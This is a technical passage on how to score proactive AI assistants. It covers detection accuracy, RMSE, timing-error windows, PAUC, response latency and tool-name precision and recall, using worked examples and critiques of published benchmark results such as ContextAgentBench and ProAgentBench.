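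Those two baselines also show why accuracy should be reported with the detection rates. With one prompt, GPT-3.5-Turbo missed almost nothing (1.0%) but intruded constantly, while DeepSeek-R1-7B rarely intruded (4.4%) but missed a great deal. Both accuracies are poor, at 67.3% and 54.4%, but they don't reveal that the models need opposite corrections.

### What the error in the need score measures

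RMSE compares the predicted need scores with the labelled ones:

RMSE = √( Σ (predicted score − labelled score)² / number of samples )

RMSE is measured in points on the five-point need scale. You can't tell from an RMSE of 1.4 whether the agent was early or late, because each sample is a single moment and the calculation doesn't include times. The errors are squared, so one two-point error adds as much as four one-point errors.

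The table shows three imaginary agents on four samples whose labels are 1, 2, 3 and 5.

| | Predicted scores | Decisions right | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 3 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Agent B | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| Agent C | 1, 2, 3, 3 | 4 of 4 | 1.0 |

Agents A and B each make one error of one point. For each agent, the squared errors add up to 1 and average 0.25, so the RMSE is 0.5. A's error turns a 2 into a 3, which crosses the threshold, so A interrupts someone who needed nothing. B's error turns a 3 into a 4, and B still steps in, as it should. Agent C underrates an urgent need by two points and has twice A's RMSE, but it makes no wrong decisions.

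When Yang and colleagues left the written reasoning out of ContextAgent's training data, accuracy with Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.874 to 0.857, while RMSE improved slightly from 1.408 to 1.397. Missed detections stayed at 0.030 and false detections rose from 0.095 to 0.112, so the extra mistakes were all needless interventions. If the test set has 294 samples, which would fit the published decimals, the drop in accuracy comes from five of them.

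That difference is small, and repeat runs may vary by more. For example, a baseline that gives Llama-3.1-8B ten worked examples has an accuracy of 75.7% in the paper's main results and 83.3% in its appendix. With the other two base models, removing the reasoning made both accuracy and RMSE worse. The ablation is therefore good evidence that the two metrics can diverge, but weak evidence about how the reasoning affects RMSE.

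RMSE is still useful because it captures differences in score that don't change whether the agent steps in. An agent that rates a medical emergency 3 and one that rates it 5 both step in, but only the 5 reflects the urgency. The difference would matter if a designer later raised the threshold or used the score to choose between a silent notification and a spoken warning.

### When the output can't be read

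Language models sometimes return an answer with no usable score, and the tester has to decide how to handle it. Suppose 10 of the 140 warranted silences in the 200-point log were really garbled replies. Accuracy stays at 85% if the tester treats them as silence, falls to 80% if the tester counts them as errors, and is 84.2% (160/190) if the tester drops them.

Yang and colleagues don't explain how they handled such outputs, but one of their results suggests that the handling affected RMSE. On samples that call for three to five tools, DeepSeek-R1-7B with the adapted prompt made the right decision 28.5% of the time and had an RMSE of 3.964. These samples all have labels of 3 or more, so on a 1-to-5 scale a correct decision can be off by at most two points and a miss by at most four. At that accuracy, the highest possible RMSE is about 3.55, so some of the predicted scores must have been outside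 the scale. Entering a 0 for each unreadable output would have this effect, and would also record the output as a decision to stay silent. Their code and data are public, and anyone reusing the benchmark should check how unreadable outputs are handled before comparing RMSE figures.

Reported scores can also reveal dropped outputs. In the 2024 ProactiveBench results, the figures for LLaMA-3.1-8B are consistent with scoring all 233 events, but those for GPT-4o are consistent with scoring only 227, so six events seem to be missing from GPT-4o's score.

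### ProAgentBench: when to help and how

The moments in ContextAgentBench are mostly invented, whereas those in ProAgentBench come from the recorded computer use described earlier. A user turning to a chatbot counts as a sign that they needed help. Recording software took a screenshot every second and logged the active app and window title. Tang and colleagues started a new event each time the user switched apps. Participants could delete any screenshot, which protects their privacy but may remove some kinds of sensitive work from the data.

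The benchmark separates "when to assist" from "how to assist". For the first task, a model is given the events of the past five minutes and predicts whether the user needs help now. Tang and colleagues score its answers by accuracy, precision, recall and F1. For the second, the model predicts what the user wants help with, and is scored on intention accuracy and semantic similarity. Intention accuracy is the share of cases in which it picks the right category, such as information lookup or coding. Semantic similarity is the cosine similarity between embeddings of its predicted request and the user's actual request to the chatbot.

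The moments used to test "when" aren't representative of an ordinary day. Tang and colleagues chose moments without a need that looked much like moments with one, and left out easy cases such as inactivity. They also seem to have included equal numbers of each kind, because the precision, recall and accuracy of every model below imply that about 50% of the test moments had a need, compared with 25.3% in the full recordings. At that rate, an agent that always intervened would get the scores in the last row.

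| Model, without worked examples | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.4% | 60.8% | 81.1% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59.3% | 55.5% | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | 54.7% | 85.7% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.9% | 52.7% | 96.2% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 51.7% | 50.9% | 94.4% | 66.1% |
| *Always intervene (calculated)* | 50% | 50% | 100% | 66.7% |

Most of these models chose to intervene nearly every time, so their high recall doesn't indicate skill. Llama-3.1-8B only matches the F1 score of always intervening, and Qwen3-VL-8B scores slightly lower. DeepSeek-V3.2 is somewhat better at distinguishing moments that call for intervention from those that don't, and its lead is much clearer in accuracy than in F1.

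Asking the models to reason step by step produced the highest F1 from prompting alone, 71.3%, for both GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. But the other figures in those two rows imply that intervening was correct in 55% and 56% of samples, so these runs probably don't cover quite the same samples. At those base rates, always intervening would score an F1 of 71% to 72%, so the apparent improvement disappears. For Qwen3-VL-8B, step-by-step reasoning cut recall from 94.4% to 17.1% and lowered accuracy to 41.0%, worse than random guessing. Tang and colleagues observed that models reasoning this way tended to imagine future problems instead of judging what the user needed at the time.

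On "how to assist", the best intention accuracy from prompting alone was 38.2%, and the highest semantic similarity was 0.305. Tang and colleagues infer from the lower percentages that it is easier to tell when to help than how. The comparison doesn't support this, because guessing gets half of the yes-or-no questions right but fewer of the intention questions, which have many more possible answers. A better baseline for intention accuracy is the score from always predicting the most common category. Information lookup makes up 35.1% of the recorded chatbot uses, so if the test has a similar mix, always predicting it would do about as well as most of the models tested.

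Training on real behaviour helped far more than prompting. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 741 recorded examples, which raised its accuracy on "when" from 57.3% to 74.0% and its F1 from 66.7% to 78.5%. The same number of synthetic examples raised accuracy only to 62.1%. Intention accuracy rose to 42.1% with the real examples and 34.8% with the synthetic ones. Arranging records of each user's past habits in a knowledge graph, which links apps and activities to the help the user sought, also raised accuracy, from 53.7% to 60.1%. The participants were mostly students, so it is unclear how well the learned patterns carry over to other workers.

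### Do current agents act too often?

Benchmarks from the second half of 2026 mostly find that agents intervene too much. Pei and colleagues report that in HALO, acting too early or too strongly accounts for more than half of the rejected responses from each of six of the ten models. In *ProEvent*, even GPT-5.1 acts at 24.0% of the steps where no action is needed, while people never act at those steps.

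The problem is worse on continuous video. *ProactEgoMem* (2026) tests models on first-person video streams. When the models only had to notify the user, recall reached 79.5%, but precision was almost always below 10%, meaning more than nine false alarms for every correct alert. The best F1 was 19.0%. In a harder version, the agent has to start a tool call, keep it going while the scene changes and judge when to stop. The highest recall on that version was 37.9%. The highest precision was 22.2%, from a model that caught 0.7% of the events.

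Language models vary in how often they step in, and some do so too rarely. In the ProactiveBench runs by Bei and colleagues, GPT-4o without a memory system made 144 offers over the 233 events, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 made 24 and missed 88% of the needs. Gemini also acted too rarely in Omni-Life, with the 3.42% recall mentioned earlier.

Some apparent errors, both false alarms and misses, also arise because the labels allow only one answer. *ProACT* (2026) studies an agent that joins conversations among several people working together. A plain chatbot used for comparison replied at every turn, so its false positive rate was 100%, but an external judge found only 34.8% of its replies at turns labelled for silence inappropriate. ProACT's own agent sometimes stayed silent at turns labelled for intervention. The judge accepted 83.5% of these silences, often because the participants were already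 answering one another, and the silences it rejected made up 4.7% of the turns labelled for intervention. The agent's miss rate is therefore about 28% by the labels and 4.7% by the judge. A lenient judge would also produce such a gap, so the true rate probably lies between the two.

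## Measuring timing error

Counting hits and false alarms shows whether an agent acted when it should have, but not how far off its timing was. For example, a reminder to leave for the train may come two minutes or an hour too early. Timing metrics compare the time of each intervention with a reference moment or span of time.

### Distance from a single moment

The signed error of an intervention is the time the agent stepped in minus the time help was due. It is negative if the agent was early and positive if it was late. Suppose a user needs help at 60, 200, 400 and 600 seconds. Agent A steps in at close to the right time twice, late once and not at all the last time. Agent B is always 15 seconds late.

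| Help due | Agent A speaks | A's error | Agent B speaks | B's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 62 s | +2 s | 75 s | +15 s |
| 200 s | 195 s | −5 s | 215 s | +15 s |
| 400 s | 430 s | +30 s | 415 s | +15 s |
| 600 s | never | – | 615 s | +15 s |

There are three common ways to average the errors e over n interventions:

- Mean signed error = Σe / n. This is 9 s for A and 15 s for B.
- Mean absolute error = Σ|e| / n. This is 12.3 s for A and 15 s for B.
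- RMSE, calculated as for need scores but in seconds. This is 17.6 s for A and 15 s for B.

The mean signed error shows whether an agent tends to be early or late, but errors in opposite directions cancel out. An agent that is a minute early half the time and a minute late the other half has a mean signed error of zero. Mean absolute error is lower for A, but RMSE is lower for B because squaring makes A's one 30-second error account for 900 of its 929 squared seconds.

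None of the averages includes A's miss, because A gave no response whose timing could be measured. A tester could count each miss as an error of P seconds. A's mean absolute error would then be (37 + P) / 4, which is worse than B's if P exceeds 23 seconds. But P has no natural value, because missing a reminder to stir the soup and missing a warning that the pan is on fire need very different penalties. It is therefore safer to report misses separately.

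B is also always 15 seconds late. If a fixed processing delay is the cause, a designer might remove the error by having the agent start that much sooner, a simple fix that isn't available for A.

### Tolerance windows

A tester can instead count an intervention as a hit if it falls within a set tolerance of the reference moment, then compute precision, recall and F1 from the hits, false alarms and misses as before. An intervention outside the tolerance counts as both a false alarm and a miss.

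| Tolerance either side | A's hits | A's F1 | B's hits | B's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 2 | 57% | 0 | 0% |
| 20 s | 2 | 57% | 4 | 100% |
| 30 s | 3 | 86% | 4 | 100% |

B goes from complete failure to a perfect score when the tolerance rises from 5 to 20 seconds, even though its behaviour doesn't change. Publishing F1 at several tolerances lets readers see such a jump.

In *YETI (YET to Intervene) Proactive Interventions by Multimodal AI Agents*, Bandyopadhyay, Bahirwani and colleagues (2025) used a five-second window around each labelled intervention because, they say, nobody has an empirical measure of the best moment to step in. Their agent watches through a headset while someone does a practical task, such as making coffee or assembling a computer, and looks for changes in the number of visible objects. They tested it on HoloAssist, a set of recordings in which a human expert guides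 the person doing the task. The fixed-threshold version had 41.9% precision and 88.3% recall.

How good that precision is depends on the width of the window, and the paper's wording could mean either five seconds to each side or five seconds in total. About 4.2% of the one-second frames in the data, or one in 24, carry an intervention label. If the window extends five seconds to each side, it takes in 11 frames, and the windows together could cover up to 46% of the video. An agent that picked frames at random could have a precision about as high as YETI's. If the window is five seconds in total, random picks would be right at most 21% of the time, and YETI is clearly better than chance. In general, a tolerance window is only informative if it is short compared with the gaps between needs.

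### Matching interventions to needs

When an agent speaks often, the tester also has to decide how to match interventions to needs. Suppose a third agent, C, speaks every ten seconds from 10 to 600 seconds, regardless of what happens. With a tolerance of 20 seconds, 18 of its 60 interventions are close enough to a need to count. If all 18 count as hits, C's precision is 30%. If each need can be matched to only one intervention, C has 4 hits and 56 false alarms, and its precision is 6.7%.

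C's timing error also depends on the matching rule. If the tester pairs each need with the closest intervention, C has an error of zero, better than both A and B. If the tester takes the first intervention within the tolerance, C is 20 seconds early every time. Choosing the closest one rewards an agent for speaking constantly, unless the tester penalizes the extra interventions.

Benchmarks for video assistants differ in how they match responses to reference times and how they treat extra responses. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* pairs responses with reference intervals one to one, maximizing the number of matches, and counts every unmatched response as a false alarm. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (2026) keeps the best response for each target and deducts points for redundant ones. *InteractionBench* (2026) takes the first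 response in each window, regardless of its content, and scores unnecessary speech separately. On this benchmark, a scripted policy that always speaks gets 98.8 for timing accuracy but 0.0 overall.

The rule for early responses can matter as much as the rule for duplicates. In *InteractionBench*, an event's window opens one second before the event and closes one second before the next event. Timing credit falls linearly from full at no delay to zero at a maximum delay. If that maximum is 30 seconds, agent B earns half credit for each of the four needs in the example and averages 0.50. Agent A earns 0.93 for the first need and nothing for the other three, so it averages 0.23. Its intervention at 195 seconds is only five seconds early, but it falls in the first need's window and counts as redundant, which leaves the second need unanswered. One version of the score in *From Perception to Prediction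 and Intervention* avoids this by assigning each response to the nearest target in time, before or after.

A stricter option is to score only the agent's first response. In one StreamingBench task, a model watches a video and must respond when a stated condition is met. Its first response must come within two seconds of the reference time, and a correct response later doesn't make up for a premature one. *Proactive Physical AI* used this task to test StreamingJev, a small model trained to decide when to speak. On 250 questions, it was on time 143 times, early 71 times and late 10 times, and it missed 26. Its accuracy was therefore 57.2%, but that score doesn't distinguish early responses from other errors. Two thirds of the errors were early responses, which would call for making the model more cautious rather than faster.

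### Useful windows

A symmetric tolerance treats early and late help alike, which is often wrong. Bei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to share some slides once they have been approved. Sharing them a minute after approval is fine, but a minute before is a mistake. The useful window opens when the slides are approved, so a clock time set in advance cannot define it.

If a window runs from a start to an end, the timing error splits into two parts:

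earliness = max(0, start − time of intervention)

lateness = max(0, time of intervention − end)

Both are zero inside the window. If the third need in the example has a useful window from 390 to 440 seconds, agent A's intervention at 430 seconds has no error, whereas measuring from the single reference moment gave an error of 30 seconds.

A timing metric can penalise early and late responses differently. *StreamReady* (2026), which tests how models answer questions about long videos, penalises an answer sharply if it comes before the evidence appears and only gently if it comes after the evidence has ended. The paper treats a late answer as hesitation, which it considers less serious than answering without evidence.

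When an intervention lasts, such as keeping directions on a display while the user walks, a tester can measure overlap. Precision becomes the share of the intervention's duration that falls inside the window, and recall the share of the window that the intervention covers. If the user needs directions from 100 to 160 seconds and the agent displays them from 120 to 180, the overlap is 40 seconds and both scores are 67%. This is the simplest form of what researchers on time-series detection call range-based precision and recall. These scores don't show whether the agent was early or late, since displaying the directions from 80 to 140 seconds would also give 67% for both.

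### Ready actions in a conversation

In conversations, the natural unit of time is the turn. Ding and colleagues compare their agent, turn by turn, with the hindsight labels for their customer-service and mortgage dialogues. The agent lists actions at every turn and gives each a status, such as pending or ready. An action that the agent says it has already triggered also counts as ready. They define three rates for each turn:

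- Proactive timing = listed actions that the reference marks as ready at this turn or a later one / all listed actions
- Fault trigger rate = ready actions outside the reference coverage / all actions the agent lists as ready
- Ready action rate = actions the agent lists as ready / all listed actions

Suppose an agent lists four actions at turn 10 of a call about a faulty product.

| Action | Agent's status | Turns at which the reference marks it as ready |
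|---|---|---|
| Look up the account | Ready | 10 to 12 |
| Verify the caller's identity | Ready | 4 to 6 |
| Issue a refund | Ready | 18 to 20 |
| Send a return label | Pending | None |

Proactive timing is 2/4, or 50%, because the look-up and the refund both have a ready turn at or after turn 10. The refund is eight turns early but gets the same credit as the look-up, which is on time. Because proactive timing never penalises acting too early, an agent could list every action it knows at the first turn and lose credit only for those that never become ready. Proactive timing therefore needs a second metric alongside it to catch premature actions, and the fault trigger rate is meant to penalise ready actions outside the reference.

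The published formula allows two readings of "outside the reference coverage", and the rate catches these timing errors under only one of them. If each action has to be ready in the reference at the current turn, the identity check and the refund are both faults, and the rate is 2/3. If the action only has to become ready at some point in the conversation, the rate is zero, and neither metric penalizes the premature refund.

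The published results don't fit the first reading. On that reading, any ready action that isn't a fault is also ready in the reference at that turn, so it counts towards proactive timing. The ready action rate could then never exceed the sum of proactive timing and the fault trigger rate. For GPT-5.1 without reasoning on the customer-service dialogues, that sum is 0.248 (0.202 + 0.046), but the ready action rate is 0.419. The fault trigger rate must therefore leave out many mistimed actions, and it probably leaves out premature ones too. The definition is also uncertain because an appendix uses the same abbreviation, FTR, for another rate, with all listed actions in the denominator.

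With that reservation, the results show a trade-off between acting early and getting an action's parameters right. Details such as an order number often come up only later in the conversation, so an agent that acts sooner has less information. When Ding and colleagues had GPT-5.1 reason before answering, its score for matching the reference parameters on the customer-service dialogues rose from 0.318 to 0.429, while its proactive timing score fell from 0.202 to 0.164.

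Training produced the same tension. They trained Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, with several kinds of reward. These are the results on the mortgage dialogues:

| What the reward favoured | Proactive timing | Fault trigger rate | Ready action rate | Parameter match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parameters | 0.026 | 0.004 | 0.061 | 0.470 |
| Proactive behaviour, graded by a model with a rubric | 0.085 | 0.036 | 0.465 | 0.206 |
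| A blend of the two | 0.050 | 0.013 | 0.156 | 0.395 |

The model trained on the rubric scored more than three times as high on proactive timing as the one trained on parameters, but less than half as high on parameter match. It also marked nearly half of its actions as ready, compared with 6% for the other model, so at least part of its better timing comes from a greater tendency to act.

On the customer-service dialogues, training with the blended reward produced the highest proactive timing (0.252) and parameter match (0.431) in the main comparison, but also the highest fault trigger rate (0.109). Among models without this training, Claude Sonnet 4 with a running record of earlier actions had the best proactive timing (0.227), with a fault trigger rate of 0.063. The trained agent acts sooner without losing accuracy in its parameters, but it triggers more actions that the reference doesn't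 support.

### Time saved

A timing score is easier to interpret if it measures something the user gains. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) studies an assistant that guides people through physical tasks such as making a cocktail or replacing a hard drive. In the recordings it uses, the assistant was reactive, so people wearing a mixed-reality headset had to ask for each new instruction. A proactive assistant could give the next instruction as soon as a step was complete, saving the time people spent checking and asking.

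To measure how much time the agent could save, the researchers needed to know when each step was complete. They first considered labelling when the person finished the action, but that moment can be unclear because people do several things at once, or put a cup in place and then keep nudging it. They labelled the state of the objects instead. A step is in its correct end state while the objects are as they would be if the person had done that step and all earlier ones correctly. A step may have no such interval, or several if the person undoes the work and redoes it.

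Two of the researchers each labelled half of the recordings and settled doubtful cases together. They could look ahead in the video. When the camera couldn't show whether the mint in a mojito was muddled enough, they trusted the person and used the moment the muddling stopped. They allowed some variation in how much people poured but no substitutions, so if someone used the wrong kind of shaker, that step and all later steps in that shaker never reached a correct end state. Because each recording had one main annotator, the paper has no figure for how often two people would have marked the same interval.

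The agent's decision point in this study is the first moment at which it judges the step complete. If that moment falls within a correct interval, the score is

share of possible time saved = (end of step − decision point) / (end of step − start of first correct interval)

In the paper's example, the agent saved 8.5 of a possible 10 seconds, or 85%. The score for a whole test is the total time saved as a percentage of what a perfect agent would have saved, so a missed step counts as zero seconds saved.

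If an agent moves on at the wrong time, the person may hear the next instruction before finishing the current one, and the harm can outweigh the time saved. Andrist and colleagues therefore report these errors separately, as a percentage of all steps, and call them the most harmful errors a model can make. With separate figures, an agent can't make up for confusing one user by saving time for another.

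The experiment compared five models and three ways of prompting on 1,179 steps, which lasted from 3 seconds to almost 8 minutes. With fixed-cadence prompting, the model answers every second whether the step is complete, based on the dialogue so far and sometimes on images or video. With one-time prompting, it estimates at the start how long the step will take. With dynamic prompting, it makes an estimate, checks again when that time is up, and either moves on or makes a new estimate. The baseline was the time an expert had needed for the same step, with or without a few seconds added.

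| Method | Wrong moves, % of steps | Possible time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | 39.6% | 35.8% |
| Expert's time + 10 s | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| Expert's time + 20 s | 11.8% | 19.7% |
| GPT-5.4, one-time | 58.1% | 26.1% |
| GPT-5.4, every second, dialogue only | 53.0% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5.4, every second, with images | 20.4% | 32.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, every second, with video | 47.9% | 45.3% |
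| Gemini 3.1 Pro, dynamic | 11.0% | 31.9% |
| Llama 3.2, dynamic | 3.0% | 0.7% |

Few methods beat the baseline of using the expert's time by much, even though that baseline ignores what the person is doing. Gemini with dynamic prompting saved 12 percentage points more of the possible time than the baseline with 20 seconds added, while making about as many wrong moves. The prompting method mattered as much as the model. GPT-5.1 with dynamic prompting made wrong moves on 48.8% of steps, more than four times as many as Gemini.

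The 11.0% partly reflects caution. The paper's accuracy and F1 for the same run imply that Gemini failed to move on when it should have for about half of the steps. When it did move on, it was wrong about 24% of the time. With video, it missed almost no steps, but about half of its moves were wrong. Llama made the fewest wrong moves because it hardly ever moved on.

Scoring each query separately would have led to the wrong choices. GPT-5.4 had a per-query F1 of 0.441 with the dialogue alone and 0.312 with images, yet the images cut its wrong moves by more than half and saved more time. The paper's 85% example shows how this can happen. The agent answers 17 queries and gets 9 right, with an F1 of 33%, but most of the errors come after the decision point, when the agent would already have moved on.

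All of these results come from recordings. They depend on the assumption that people would have used the saved time well, and they exclude the models' computing time. Andrist and colleagues put off a live study because errors this frequent would frustrate people and make the timing hard to judge.

### Combining timing and content

*ProactiveVideoQA* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2025) introduced PAUC (Proactive Area Under Curve), which scores both the timing and the correctness of a model's answers. The model gets a question at the start of a video and has to answer when the relevant events appear. Each reference answer has a time window. Whenever the model says something in that window, GPT-4.1 grades everything the model has said in the window so far as wrong (0), partly correct (1) or mostly correct (2). PAUC is the area under the graph of these grades over time, as a share of the largest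 possible area.

A setting ω, from 0 to 1, determines how much timing matters. It moves each response time tᵢ towards the start of the window:

uᵢ = a + (1 − ω)(tᵢ − a)

For m responses with grades s₁ to sₘ, the score is

PAUC = [0.5(u₁ − a) + Σ sᵢ(uᵢ₊₁ − uᵢ) + sₘ(b − uₘ)] / [2(b − a)]

with the sum running from i = 1 to m − 1. The 0.5 is the grade for silence before the first response, which Wang and colleagues set above zero because saying nothing is better than being wrong.

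Suppose a window lasts 20 seconds, and the model gives a partly correct answer after 5 seconds and completes it after 10. With ω = 0, the area is 0.5 × 5 + 1 × 5 + 2 × 10 = 27.5 out of 40, a score of 0.69. With the recommended ω = 0.5, the two times shift to 2.5 and 5 seconds, and the score is 0.84. With ω = 1, timing no longer matters and the score is 1. A complete answer given at the last instant scores 0.25, 0.63 and 1 with ω = 0, 0.5 and 1.

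A model that never speaks scores 25 out of 100, so that is the effective baseline. On surveillance video, VideoLLM-Online, a model built for proactive use, scored exactly 25.0 at every setting of ω, the same as a silent model. InternVL-2.5 scored 21.5 on the same task at ω = 0.5, so by this measure its answers were worse than silence.

Wang and colleagues tested whether counting timing brings PAUC closer to what people want by showing annotators pairs of answers from two models and asking which they preferred. On surveillance video, kappa between the annotators and PAUC was 0.45 when timing counted (ω = 0.5) and 0.31 when it didn't (ω = 1). Counting timing also raised kappa by 0.04 to 0.14 on the three other types of video. The annotators agreed with one another only moderately, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.55, partly because the researchers had chosen close cases. These results support counting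 timing, but they don't show that 0.5 is the best value of ω.

AURA 2.0, which *Beyond Answering* (2026) presented in November, scored 58.8 on the benchmark's web videos at ω = 0.5, above the best 2025 result of 55.0. On the other three types of video, GPT-4.1-mini's 2025 scores are still 6 to 13 points higher than AURA 2.0's.

*Proactive Physical AI* compared PAUC with a stricter measure of content on 200 videos from the same benchmark. The stricter measure, called Outcome, is the share of reference answers that a system conveyed in full with responses it began inside the window. The paper's own system, ProAgent (unrelated to ProAgentBench), uses StreamingJev to decide when to speak and a larger model to decide what to say. These are the results when the systems had an explicit question to work on:

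| System | Full answers (Outcome) | PAUC | Unmatched responses per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 0.152 | 0.412 | 2.49 |
| ProAgent | 0.143 | 0.613 | 0.04 |
| MiniCPM-V-4.6 | 0.097 | 0.540 | 20.06 |

GPT-6 gave slightly more full answers, but ProAgent scored much higher on PAUC, which also gives credit for partial answers and speed. A system that stays silent scores 0.25 on PAUC, and ProAgent's gain over that baseline was more than twice GPT-6's. Each system conveyed only about one answer in seven in full, so ProAgent's high PAUC must come largely from partial answers. Which system is better therefore depends on how much the user values partial answers.

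MiniCPM ranked second on PAUC even though it made an unmatched remark every three seconds, because only responses inside a window affect the score. A user would probably have switched it off. PAUC should be reported alongside a false-alarm rate, as it is in the paper.

### Response latency

An agent can recognise a need at the right moment and still speak too late, because producing a response takes time. This delay is called response latency. *Proactive Physical AI* measures it from the start of the processing that leads to a response until the first words appear. ProAgent's mean latency was 1.07 seconds and GPT-6's was 16.59 seconds, including the time data took to travel to a remote service and back.

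Such a delay can use up the whole reply window. In the full ProactiveVideoQA benchmark, these windows average 5.5 seconds for web videos and 29.2 seconds for first-person videos, the two types in this comparison. GPT-6 also completed only one decision every 14 seconds, while ProAgent completed almost five a second. On the StreamingBench task, which measures timing by the video's clock and ignores processing time, GPT-6 was on time for 73.2% of questions and StreamingJev for 57.2%. The tasks differ, but the results suggest that much of GPT-6's trouble in the live test came from slowness rather than poor judgement about when to speak.

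Low latency doesn't ensure that a model chooses the right time to respond, however. When the researchers replaced StreamingJev with the base model it was trained from, latency hardly changed, at 1.09 seconds, but PAUC fell from 0.613 to 0.336.

An average latency can hide occasional long delays. Suppose one agent always takes five seconds, and another takes one second nine times out of ten and 41 seconds the tenth time. Both average five seconds, but if the useful window lasts ten seconds, the second agent is late for one need in ten and the first is never late. Reporting both the median and the 95th percentile shows this difference, and one can change without the other. When StreamingJev skipped parts of the picture that hadn't changed, its median decision time fell from 240 to 214 milliseconds, but the 95th percentile stayed at 270.

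An average delay covers only the needs the agent responded to, so it should be reported with the number of misses. In the example at the start of this section, agent A has a median absolute error of 5 seconds and agent B has a median of 15 seconds, but A missed a quarter of the needs. An agent can even improve its average by staying silent whenever it is running late. To guard against this, *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that follow live video, reports the median delay over answered windows, the share of all target windows that got no response, and the share of all responses that were false alarms.

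*Proactive Physical AI* reports less about its test with a small robot, giving only the mean absolute timing error and a score for completed events. On 20 cases that called for a warning, ProAgent's mean error was 1.26 seconds and Claude Fable 5's was 21.39 seconds. Claude Fable 5's mean could come from twenty warnings that were each about 21 seconds off, or from sixteen that were nearly perfect and four that were more than 100 seconds off. The first pattern would suggest a constant delay and the second occasional failures to notice the danger, which would need different fixes.

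## Scoring the choice of tools: precision and recall over tool names

Once an agent decides to help, a tester can score its choice of tools by comparing the names of the tools it called with the names in the reference label. The tester checks the arguments separately. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match the label, and recall is the share of the label's calls that the agent made.

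### Sets, repeats and order

Suppose the label for the bus-stop case lists three tools, which look up the user's location, the time and the bus timetable. The agent looks up the location, checks the timetable twice and books a taxi.

The simplest comparison treats both lists as sets, which ignores repeats. The agent's set is location, timetable and taxi. Two of these three are in the label, so precision is 2/3. The agent called two of the label's three tools, so recall is also 2/3.

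If repeats count, a tool can match only as many times as the label lists it, so the second timetable look-up goes unmatched. Two of the agent's four calls now match, so precision falls to 2/4. Recall stays at 2/3, and F1 drops from 67% to 57%.

Ignoring repeats can also hide an omission. *Agentic or Tool use*, from the documentation of Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating LLM applications, gives an example in which a user asks for the weather in Paris and London. The label lists the weather tool twice. An agent that checks only Paris has a recall of 100% if the tester compares sets of names, but 50% if repeats count.

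Neither method accounts for the order of calls, which sometimes matters. The timetable tool needs the name of a stop, so the agent may have to find the location first, but it can check the clock at any point. The strictest rule requires exactly the label's calls in the label's order. A softer rule sets the number of matches to the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of calls that appears in both lists in the same order, with gaps allowed.

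The table applies these rules to the original case and two others, with the same label of location, clock and timetable.

| Rule | Location, timetable, timetable, taxi | Location, clock, timetable, taxi | Timetable, location, clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 over sets | 67% | 86% | 100% |
| F1 counting repeats | 57% | 86% | 100% |
| F1 over the longest common subsequence | 57% | 86% | 67% |
| All label tools present, any order | Fail | Pass | Pass |
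| Same set of tools | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Same calls in the same order | Fail | Fail | Fail |

An agent that makes all three look-ups and then books an unwanted taxi still has an F1 of 86%. It also passes the any-order test, which Google Cloud defines as 1 if all the reference calls appear in the agent's list and 0 otherwise. As worded, that rule doesn't penalise extra calls. None of the six rules accounts for what a call does, so every score in the table would be the same if the agent had checked the weather instead of booking the taxi.

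### One name for several formulas

Evaluation toolkits use similar names for different comparisons. In the testing toolkit DeepEval, the *Tool Correctness* metric divides the number of correct tools by the number the agent called, which is precision. In the documentation's example, the only expected tool is a web search, and the agent calls the web search and one other tool. It scores 0.5, which is exactly the default pass mark. DeepEval's 2025 documentation also describes a related metric for tests with images, which divides by the number of expected tools. This is recall, and the same two calls would score 1.

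"Tool Call Accuracy" is just as ambiguous. In the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, it is the number of correct calls divided by the number of reference calls, so it is also a form of recall. In Ragas, it is the accuracy of the arguments multiplied by 1 if the sequence of tools matches and by 0 if it doesn't. The agent that checks the timetable twice and books a taxi would score 67% by the first formula and 0% by the second.

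A worked example in the Ragas documentation gives the wrong F1 score. For two correct calls and one extra call, it lists an F1 of 0.67, which is the precision. Recall is 1, so the page's own formula gives an F1 of 0.80.

### Averaging over samples

A tester can combine results across a benchmark's samples in two ways. Per-sample averaging computes an F1 for each sample and takes the mean. Pooling adds up the counts from all samples and computes a single F1 from the totals.

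Suppose one sample needs one tool and the agent calls it. Another needs four tools, and the agent makes four calls but gets only one right. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.25, so the per-sample average is 0.625. Pooling the two samples gives five calls by the agent, five in the labels and two matches, for an F1 of 0.40. Per-sample averaging weights every sample equally, while pooling gives more weight to samples with many calls. If those samples are also the hardest in a benchmark, the pooled score will tend to be lower.

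Papers don't always specify how they averaged their scores, but readers may be able to infer it from the results. For ContextAgent built on Llama-3.1-8B, Yang and colleagues report a precision of 0.660, a recall of 0.627 and an F1 of 0.626. The harmonic mean of that precision and recall is 0.643. The gap is too large for rounding, so the published F1 must be an average of per-sample scores.

Average F1 can be lower than both average precision and average recall, even with only two samples. In the first sample, the label lists two tools and the agent calls only one of them, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. In the second, the label lists one tool and the agent calls that tool and an unneeded one, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 1. Precision and recall both average 0.75, but F1 is 0.67 in each sample, so it averages 0.67.

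These are some of the benchmark's scores for tool names, which it compares as sets:

| Agent | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ten worked examples | 0.788 | 0.690 | 0.715 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ten worked examples | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.703 |
| ContextAgent on DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.676 | 0.648 | 0.647 |
| ContextAgent on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.660 | 0.627 | 0.626 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten worked examples | 0.631 | 0.565 | 0.582 |
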